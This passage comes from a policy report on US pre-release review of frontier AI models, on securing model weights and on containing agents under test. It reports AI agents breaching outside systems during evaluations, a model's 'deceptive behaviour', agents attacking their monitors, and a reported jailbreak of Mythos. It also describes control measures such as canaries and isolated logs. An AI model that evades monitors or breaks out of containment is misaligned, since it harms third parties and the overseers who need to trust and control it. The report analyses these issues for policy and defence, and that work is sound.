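An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, Tom's Hardware reported. One reason to keep it voluntary is that an executive order can't impose new duties on companies unless Congress has already given the President that power. De Mooy noted that the government had no statutory authority to demand the models unless it invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. A voluntary scheme was also quick to set up, and companies may be more open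 with testers they have invited in.

The case for mandatory review is that the developer that most needs checking may not volunteer. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, made a version of this argument in November, and also argued that private testing organisations lacked the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. His American AI Security Act, introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before first deploying it, and again after a substantial modification. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that deployment would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. The deadline would prevent slow testing from blocking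 a model indefinitely, but it would also allow a model to be deployed before its review was finished.

The present scheme may not be entirely voluntary for the largest companies. Industry executives have said that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Secrecy adds to the pressure. A developer can find out whether its model passes a classified threshold only by approaching the government, as hightechir argued in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

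Two think tanks that usually disagree about regulation have gone further. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a de facto involuntary system of preapproval. The centre-left Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion. Both relied on events outside section 3, including the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order. OpenAI agreed to limit a release two weeks later. The timing fits their account, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI feared similar treatment.

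### Thirty days or ninety

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft gave the government up to 90 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14. The later text cut this to 30 days, which Sean Cooksey, managing director of the Washington lobbying firm BGR, called a minor win for the technology industry. BGR compared the two texts and found them otherwise nearly the same.

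A longer review has greater drawbacks when models improve quickly. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, which implies growth of about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90 days. After a three-month wait, a model might have to compete with a much stronger one from a developer that had skipped the review. Defenders would also wait longer for a tool that could help them.

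The case for 90 days is that testing involves more than running the model. Twelve runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would take about three weeks in sequence, though testers can do them in parallel. Testers then have to study what the model did, check for mistakes in the set-up and decide what to tell defenders. If the model passes every existing test, they also have to build harder ones, and AISI took five months to build Zero Energy.

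Thirty days is probably enough to test whether a model passes a threshold that testers already know how to measure, but it's much less likely to be enough to discover an ability that nobody expected. The order doesn't regulate the gap between partner release and public release, which may matter more to defenders than the length of the government's window.

### Capability or computing power

The Biden administration had taken a different approach. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. Until the department set more detailed conditions, the requirement applied to any model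 trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Reporting was compulsory under the Defense Production Act, but the government did not get the models themselves to test. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The interim threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections. At full capacity, a cluster at this threshold would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs would take longer, because computers rarely reach their theoretical maximum.

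A developer can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, and an outsider can check the estimate against the hardware. A computing threshold is also clear to everyone. But computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do in a cyber attack. De Mooy pointed out that developers can keep a training run just under the threshold, that better methods produce the same abilities with less computing, and that further training can add skills with little extra computing.

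A capability threshold measures the danger more directly. Its main disadvantage is that a developer can't be sure whether a model will cross it until the model exists, and keeping the threshold secret makes planning even harder. Ramkumar reported that developers and the White House could interpret the framework's general definition of state-of-the-art capabilities differently.

De Mooy suggested combining the two approaches, so that developers would know from a public screen when to expect a review, and a classified benchmark would determine the result. Export controls have worked similarly for decades. Companies could check an encryption key's length or a processor's speed to see whether a rule applied to them, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Combining them seems better than using either threshold alone. The screen could be loose, since it would only need to ensure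 that strong models were tested.

| Scheme | What brings a model in | Compulsory? | What the government gets | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | At first, more than 10²⁶ operations in training | Yes | Reports on training, security and tests | None; reporting was continuous |
| Draft of May 2026 | A standard set by the government | No | Access to the model | Up to 90 days |
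| Executive Order 14409 | A classified capability threshold | No | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Commerce Department rules | Yes | Access to the model, with details of training, tests and plans | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |

### The NSA or CAISI

When Trump signed the order, CAISI was already running a government scheme to test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements with the centre in 2024 and renegotiated them in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's work covers biological and chemical weapons as well as cyber attack, whereas section 3 covers only cyber capabilities.

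Developers often give CAISI model versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that the agreements also allow tests after release, and that specialists from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce. NSA staff could therefore have taken part even in a review led by CAISI.

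CAISI is politically vulnerable. It has no permanent basis in law, and the administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

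The NSA has a more secure position and knows more about attackers, but giving it the lead leaves no obvious outsider to catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists recommended that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already hold the necessary clearances and don't depend on money from AI developers. They do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies.

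### The reviews of GPT-5.6 and Astra

The first well-documented case predates the framework. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that officials had asked for a limited start. It described the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, chief executive Sam Altman went further with staff, telling them that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

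The sequence here differed from the one in section 3. The order gives the government time before partners receive a model, but in this case the delay came between the partner release and the public one. It also remains unclear when the review period began or what would have happened if officials had wanted more time. The case is better evidence of the government's influence over OpenAI than of how a normal review would work.

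The framework was due on 1 August, and a White House official told Axios on 3 August that it had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a meeting on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the three companies had seen the draft but not the final version. White House staff went over the framework with companies at the meeting, which Nvidia, a maker of AI chips and open models, also attended.

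OpenAI's Astra came next. In early August, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. OpenAI had also told the administration that it planned to delay the release. Altman later confirmed that the review had taken place and called it productive. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, he said that the process wasn't mandatory but that "we of course did it".

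OpenAI began releasing the model in early September, so the agencies had less than a month to review it unless they had already started when OpenAI made its promise. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. It is not publicly known whether the government's findings influenced that decision, or whether the NSA formally designated Astra as a covered model. The case shows that a developer submitted a major model after the framework was complete, which outsiders could not confirm in August.

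### The reported exemption for open models

The framework would reportedly exempt American open-weight models. Ramkumar, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber skills would have to submit them for the voluntary review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported an exemption. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) repeated the claim, qualified with the word "reportedly".

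The order contains no such exemption, and Section 3 refers to "AI models" without distinguishing between open and closed ones. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) confirmed only that open-source models were discussed at the meeting on 4 August. The exemption is plausible, and reporting from more than one newsroom supports it, but nobody can check it without the framework.

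If the reports are right, the exemption would have little effect while open models remain well behind closed ones, and it would spare small developers the cost of a review. It would become a problem once open models have dangerous skills, which could happen during 2027 by Haigh's forecast. A company can restrict or withdraw a closed model after release, but it can't recall copies of open weights that people have already downloaded, so testing a model with such skills before release is more valuable if the model is open. An exemption based on capability, rather than on how the developer distributes the model, would have avoided this problem.

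### Developments from October to December

The administration spent the autumn on other measures, and section 3 appears not to have changed. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that one unknown was whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Five days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form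 an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January.

The accord could fill a gap in the order because it includes monitoring models during training, not just before release. But the companies hire the auditors themselves and the accord creates no legal duty, so it doesn't replace a government test. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, introduced on 10 November, would make testing compulsory, but it was still in committee when Gottheimer promoted it a week later.

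### Testing in Britain

Britain's AISI also tests models before release and depends on the companies' consent to do so. But it has no covered category to administer, no official role in choosing who gets a model early and no fixed 30-day window. It publishes some of its results, while CAISI, its closest American counterpart, has reportedly had to stop publishing its own for now.

Publication is useful because it lets outsiders allow for a test's faults. AISI disclosed the set-up error on Zero Energy, so readers could lower their estimate of what the test proved. If a classified benchmark contained a similar error, only people with clearances could notice it. Publishing success rates and running costs also gives attackers little they could use.

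Publication has been slow, though, and the Zero Energy results came too late to affect how OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Before a release, private advice to the developer may help more than published results. The reverse may be true afterwards, so a government could use both.

The two systems also depend on each other. Most of the models that AISI tests come from American companies, so a strict non-disclosure rule in the American framework could reduce Britain's access to them. Axios could not establish in August whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. AISI still had pre-release access to major American models in October, which suggests that any such rule had not ended that access by then.

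### How a review can miss a dangerous model

The simplest failure is that a developer does not take part. Ramkumar reported that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, and Meta might not have to, because their models might not count as state of the art. xAI has an agreement with CAISI, which gives CAISI another chance to identify a strong model. Meta was not among the five companies with such agreements in May, and in August it disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A developer can also misjudge its own model, and companies that officials never briefed would find it especially hard to know whether to ask for a review. The failure would be discovered if CAISI or AISI tested a model after release and found skills well above the threshold, or if attackers found those skills first.

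A developer might also use the model internally for months. The government's window depends on a planned release to others, and nothing in section 3 limits what a company does before then. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it announced its plans for outside evaluation. On 1 August, it had published Astra's solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, and a few days later it paused internal activities that didn't meet its new security rules. In July, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, though Astra was not involved. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. The order allows a developer to approach the government about a model "under development", but the developer decides when. One remedy would be to start the review when a company first gives a model broad internal access or lets it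 act on its own.

Small upgrades are harder to police. A model that scores 95% of the threshold and then receives three updates, each raising its score by 5%, would cross the threshold with the second update and end about 10% above it. No single update looks like a new model, so the model would never become a covered one unless someone tested it again. The results of the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower show that this risk is real. Section 3 has no rule for updates. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would require another review after a "substantial modification", but that wouldn't catch a series of minor ones unless regulators added up their effects. Regular retesting of models near the threshold would work better.

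Testers can also run out of time, even when everyone cooperates. They may receive the model late, get a version whose safeguards hide its abilities, or have too few staff to examine what it did. These problems would be hard to see from outside because the government could announce that it had tested the model after either a rushed review or a thorough one. De Mooy proposed that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. If most reviews lasted only a few days, or if officials regularly issued urgent warnings about abilities they had missed, the time allowed for review would be too short or there would be too few testers.

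## What agencies ask AI developers to secure

A review before release achieves little if someone steals the model first. Stealing a frontier model spares the thief the cost of training it, which is far higher than the cost of running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of using a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argued that the theft of unreleased models was the real danger to the United States and that companies couldn't prevent it alone.

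The NSA lists training data, the software used in training and the whole development process as assets to protect, along with model weights. The table gives the main assets, with evidence that an assessor could reasonably ask to see.

| Asset | Threat | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies them and runs the model without safeguards | Few copies, in restricted storage, behind software that won't export them | An inventory of copies; the result of a staged theft |
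| Training data | An attacker plants examples that give the model a hidden fault | Quarantine, testing, digital signatures, records of origin | A sample of files traced back to their sources |
| Code and research methods | A spy or employee passes on a valuable technique | Restricted access to code, documents and meetings | Access lists compared with what each job requires |
| Training and test systems | An intruder gets in, or a model gets out | Isolated machines, a short list of permitted connections, a quick way to shut down | An attempt to reach a forbidden address from inside; a timed shutdown drill |
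| Staff access | A criminal or foreign state bribes, threatens or plants an employee | Vetting, monitoring, two people to approve sensitive actions | Approval records compared with access logs |
| Customer access | A rival uses the model's answers to train its own | Usage limits and monitoring of accounts | Whether the developer catches test accounts that imitate a rival |

### Weights, data and research methods

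Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. A frontier model can fill terabytes of storage, so a thief has to move a lot of data, and a developer can watch for that. The first step is to reduce the number of copies. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting models from the most capable states, said in the talk *Security* that some researchers were still keeping weights on their laptops.

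Poisoned training data is harder to deal with. An attacker might plant text on a website that the developer is likely to copy. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies recommended digital signatures, trusted infrastructure and records of where data came from, ExecutiveGov (2025) reported. In 2026 the NSA and its allies advised organisations to quarantine and test outside data before moving it into internal systems, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. But a signature shows only that nobody has altered a file since its owner signed it, and the file may already have been poisoned by then. Testing may miss the poison too, because detecting it reliably is still an unsolved research problem, according to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the task force's draft standard.

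Research methods are the hardest to protect, because a few lines of code may convey an important improvement. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identified 44 ways of stealing such knowledge and noted that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen could give some of it away. Limits on outgoing data work well for terabytes of weights but are almost useless for methods this compact. AI developers have also begun to discover techniques for breaking encryption, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* pointed out that thieves might want those too.

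### Staff and customers

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. The experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to a model's weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought limiting access to so few was unnecessary or unworkable. Software that restricts copying can ease this conflict by letting hundreds of researchers use a model that only a handful can copy.

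The draft SL5 standard divides staff into five tiers. Checks become more thorough as access increases, up to interviews with the employee and their referees. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they need a second person present. Thiergart and colleagues considered this the closest private companies could get to government clearances, but weren't sure it would be enough against a hostile state.

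Customers can extract much of a model's value without access to its weights. In "distillation", a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, FBI and CISA made the same accusation against six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

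ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies asked American developers to look for accounts with unusual usage and to compare findings with cloud providers and each other. Cooperation matters because the Chinese companies reportedly buy subscriptions in bulk through intermediaries, which makes limits on each account easy to evade. The agencies also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which is riskier because an innocent customer with unusual usage could receive worse answers without knowing it.

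### How the advice became more specific

The agencies wrote their early advice for a wide audience. The NSA said the joint guidelines of November 2023 were meant to help developers, providers and system owners. Its own guidance of April 2024 was mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. BABL AI's *NSA Unveils Comprehensive Guidance for Secure Deployment of AI Systems* reports that this guidance recommended hardened interfaces and hardware-level protection for model weights. The advice is sound but leaves most of the decisions to the reader.

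Britain's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice (2025) was a step towards guidance an assessor could use, because it sets out 13 principles and separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). The government intended it as the basis of a global standard, according to DCNN Magazine. The European standards body ETSI built a technical specification on the same principles. But the Code sets a baseline for AI systems in general, so the same principles apply to a company with a customer service chatbot and to a frontier laboratory.

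| Text | Main audience | Examples of what it asks | Can an assessor check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidelines, 2023 | Developers, providers, system owners | Security in design, development, deployment and operation | Mostly a matter of judgement |
| NSA deployment guidance, 2024 | Organisations running AI systems | Harden the interfaces to weights; log attempts to gain access | The logs, yes; "hardened" needs a definition |
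| UK Code and ETSI specification, 2025 | Developers and operators of AI systems | Separate environments for development; security tests before release | Often, though not how strong the protection is |
| Joint data guidance, 2025 | Organisations that train or run AI systems | Signatures and records of origin | Yes, by sampling files |
| Distillation advisory, 2026 | US AI companies | Monitor accounts; share findings | Only with access to customer records |
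| Key practices, October 2026 | Organisations training or testing highly capable agents | Permit only listed network connections; verify containment before restarting | Yes, largely by trying to break the controls |

None of the texts in the table carries a penalty of its own.

### RAND's five security levels

Each RAND security level is a set of defences meant to stop a particular kind of attacker. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for five kinds of attacker. It generally assigned a security measure to the lowest level whose attacker could realistically use the method that the measure was meant to block. The ratings roughly summarise the experts' opinions and don't measure how often attacks succeed.

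| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Security tools that any company can easily get |
| SL2 | More skilled outsiders, but not insiders | Good industry practice everywhere, with weights in a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Fewer people with access, software that resists copying, two independent layers of security |
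| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Protections built into hardware, isolated storage, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, but RAND is less confident about the higher levels. It defines a level 3 system as "likely" to stop the attackers it is designed for, but a level 5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Its experts agreed closely about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some believed that level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

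The levels also cover only the theft of weights. A laboratory could reach level 4 and still have its research methods stolen, or let a model attack someone else's network during a test.

In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible, and the requirements in the draft SL5 standard show why. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard to defend against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for a network with no outside connections, containing smaller "enclaves" for the model weights. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across distant data centres. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to switch to this system within six months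 of deciding to. That requires early work on buildings and chips, which are hard to change later.

### From level 3 to level 4

A laboratory that meets level 3 keeps its weights on dedicated machines, gives staff access through restrictive software, has outside specialists regularly try to break in, and runs a programme to look for insider threats. To reach level 4, it has to assume that a state agency can defeat any of its software, perhaps with several zero-days (flaws that the maker doesn't know of or hasn't fixed).

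The laboratory therefore has to move critical protections into hardware. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A thief could remove a terabyte in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need almost four months at 100 kilobytes a second, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing.

But answers to customers have to leave by the same route. If a token takes about four bytes, 100 kilobytes a second is enough for 500 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. A service with 50,000 such users would need 100 times the capacity, and an attacker who controlled all of that capacity could copy out the terabyte in 28 hours. This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about these limits, which seem much more useful for an unreleased model with a few hundred internal users than for a popular product.

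Level 4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. Even someone who controls the rest of the machine shouldn't be able to read the weights. Laboratories need chip makers' help to achieve this, and influencing a new chip design takes years. Thiergart and colleagues noted that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the host computer's main processor, and that chip makers' security models didn't cover physical attacks.

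Staff would notice other changes more. The laboratory would ban unauthorised devices, since a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. It would require advance approval for every program, vet its investors and occasionally test employees' integrity. Security staff would gain the authority to refuse compromises that other departments wanted. They would also try to steal the weights themselves, and the results would probably be the most convincing evidence an assessor could get.

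The laboratory would need four independent layers of security instead of two. If each layer had a one in ten chance of failing against a particular attack, two layers would both fail once in 100 attempts, and four once in 10,000. That calculation would be wrong if the layers shared a weakness, such as one administrator who could switch them all off.

RAND says that level 4 demands significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels, but it gives no figure. If, for example, each change to code that touches the weights had to wait a day for review, an experiment that needed 15 changes, each depending on the last, would finish 15 days later. If researchers could make 12 of those changes on a smaller, less sensitive model, they would lose only three days. The delay therefore depends heavily on how much work needs the full weights, which a laboratory could measure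 before committing to level 4.

### Where the laboratories stand

Developers don't publish which level they have reached, so outsiders know very little about it. In May 2025, Thiergart's own impression was that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3. She thought a few might have started on parts of level 4, and some were much further behind. Her estimate is now 19 months old.

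More recent evidence is indirect. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, proposed 262 controls for level 3 and said that developers could introduce them within six to 12 months. The plan would have little purpose if every developer had already reached that level. The summer's incidents show that some developers misjudged the boundaries of their own test networks, but not how well those companies protect their weights. The external auditors that six technology companies agreed to hire by 31 December could provide better evidence, if the companies let them publish their findings.

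### Containing the model under test

Before the summer of 2026, agencies mostly told developers to keep attackers out. Then models reached real systems during security evaluations. On 4 August the NCSC published a statement by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, about models' "unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, human-like deceptive behaviour". He called for strong safeguards from the start, real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected, and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

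UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* noted that Whitehouse discussed no individual cases. He referred developers to the NCSC's existing guidance for details. But he described a wider problem, in which a developer must now also protect other people's systems from its own model. That model might already have access to powerful tools and a reason to use them.

Tighter security alone would not have prevented every incident. In a case involving AISI's own tests, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the provider's filters, both of which were common practice. AISI said that the model had not escaped from a closed environment. Stricter containment also has drawbacks, because a model that can't reach the internet may appear less capable than it is, and testers would have to build realistic substitutes for the services it would normally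 use.

American agencies gave more detailed advice on 16 October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents that use "super intelligence", the administration's new term for advanced AI. CAISI and the NSA's AI Security Center, both renamed to match the term, helped to write them. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies told developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls on them. They advised giving each agent only the access its task requires, running it on single-use machines where possible, and routing any network traffic through a monitored gateway to a short list of permitted addresses. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should pay particular attention to any way someone could copy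 the weights or run the model unobserved.

Developers should also assume that an agent may attack the software that monitors it. The agencies recommend keeping monitors and logs where the agent can't access them, and planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if the agent accesses one. If something goes wrong, the system should automatically stop the agent and pause similar ones. Before restarting, staff can replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. The agencies also warn against retraining a model in a way that makes its misbehaviour harder to detect. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving might teach it to evade the monitor.

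The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach its operator's limits. They don't treat an action as uninstructed if the agent was obeying instructions that an outsider hid in a web page. This distinction helps investigators find the cause, but a company whose network the agent damages suffers either way. The distinction could also tempt a developer to blame an outsider for its own model's behaviour, so the detailed logs that the agencies recommend are important.

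After an incident, developers should preserve the model's weights and intermediate versions as evidence, as far as the investigation requires. This conflicts with the usual advice on theft, such as RAND's recommendation to keep as few copies as possible, in a few guarded places. A developer can follow both if it protects the evidence as well as it protects the live model, but a copy left on an investigator's machine would be an obvious target.

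### What agencies can share

Developers most need the agencies' help against foreign states. RAND's experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, but they agreed much less about what state attackers could do. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so developers can't learn from them without help.

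In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the U.S. Congress told the NSA's director to publish guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. The guidance may be classified or unclassified, and almost a year later no unclassified version appears to be available. A House bill, as summarised by Congress Docket, would have the NSA write a playbook with general advice for companies and possibly a classified annex.

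A classified annex would reach few of the people who have to act on it. Thiergart said that US clearances took too long for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff were not American citizens. A cleared head of security might learn that a foreign agency can break into a particular network device, then have to order engineers to remove the device without telling them why.

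Public advice reaches everyone, but it is often too vague to audit. For example, an assessor couldn't clearly fail a laboratory on an instruction to "harden" an interface. The draft SL5 standard suggests how advice could be specific without revealing secrets. It requires traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, following an NSA rule. An assessor can check for the two devices without knowing which products the NSA distrusts. Agencies could turn more of their secret knowledge into requirements like this one. But developers couldn't judge for themselves whether an expensive measure was worthwhile, so someone independent with a clearance would need to review the requirements.

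Developers have helped to write some of these texts. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the SL5 draft, though the draft says that this doesn't imply endorsement. Members of a NIST consortium commented on the October practices. Industry's reservations are mainly about speed. Among the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 of whom were senior staff at frontier AI companies, the most controversial measures were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Thiergart, whose task force works with the laboratories, said that the strict separation of information typical of secret government programmes would reduce their productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would move to a remote data centre. A developer that adopted such measures alone could fall behind its rivals, which is one argument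 for imposing the same requirements on all of them.

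## How requests to developers become binding

A government can hold every leading developer to the same security requirements only if it can make reluctant ones comply. The United States has no federal law written for that purpose, but the federal government controls exports and decides what its agencies and contractors may buy. In 2026 it used both powers against Anthropic. The European Union and some American states have passed laws that apply to developers directly. The White House has also collected signed promises, which have no legal force.

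| Lever | Legal basis | Trigger | Published criteria | Right of challenge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order | Export Administration Regulations | Commerce Department sees a national security risk in foreign access | None for a model's cyber skills | Narrow, because Congress exempted export decisions from most ordinary court review | Fines; up to 20 years in prison for wilful breaches |
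| Supply-chain-risk designation | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) and a parallel defence statute | A finding that someone could sabotage or manipulate a product | Broad definitions in the statutes | Petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days under FASCSA; a district court case under the other statute | Exclusion from defence contracts |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU regulation | A model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Yes, in the Act and a code of practice | A hearing before any fine, then the EU's courts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
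| California's frontier AI law | State statute | More than 10²⁶ training operations; the main duties need revenue above $500 million | Yes | Defence in court against the state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State statute | Similar to California's | Yes | Defence in court | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | None | A company signs | Four general commitments | Not needed | None |

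A developer can read the European and state rules and prepare for them, but it couldn't have prepared for the export order in the same way because no published rule specified which cyber capabilities would lead to one.

### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that restrict help with hacking, and gave Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, the company received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

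Anthropic responded by shutting down both versions for everyone, because it couldn't reliably screen users by nationality (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Its customers faced the same problem, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A bank using Fable 5 in its own software, for example, might have had to stop foreign staff from using any tool that sent requests to the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

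The directive came as a letter, which Anthropic said gave no details of the security concern. Accounts of the advice behind it conflict. Three days after the order, Hoefer reported that officials had acted after another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos (bypassed its safeguards). Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the technique consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. A security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. According to a single source, officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

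Anthropic had an interest in making the finding sound trivial. But a ban on foreigners is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since American criminals could use the jailbreak just as well. The ban makes more sense if officials were worried about China. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the letter.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, so the order lasted 18 days and the shutdown about 19. Neither side mentioned any change to the model in its announcement. Zafar (2026) noted in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had never explained the controls.

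Lutnick's word "approve" is hard to reconcile with the clause in Executive Order 14409 that rules out licensing. The Commerce Department probably didn't breach the order, because it relied on a different law, which *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies as the Export Administration Regulations. In practice, though, a developer had to wait for the government's approval before it could sell its model again.

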